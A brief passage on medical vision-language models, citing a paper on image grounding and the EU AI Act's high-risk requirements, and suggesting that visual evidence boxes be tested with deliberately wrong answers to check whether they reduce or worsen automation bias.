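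According to *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, the EU AI Act classes medical VLMs as high-risk and requires measures to counter automation bias and ensure human oversight. A developer might offer boxes as one of those measures, but would need to test them with deliberately wrong answers to know whether they reduce automation bias or add to it.
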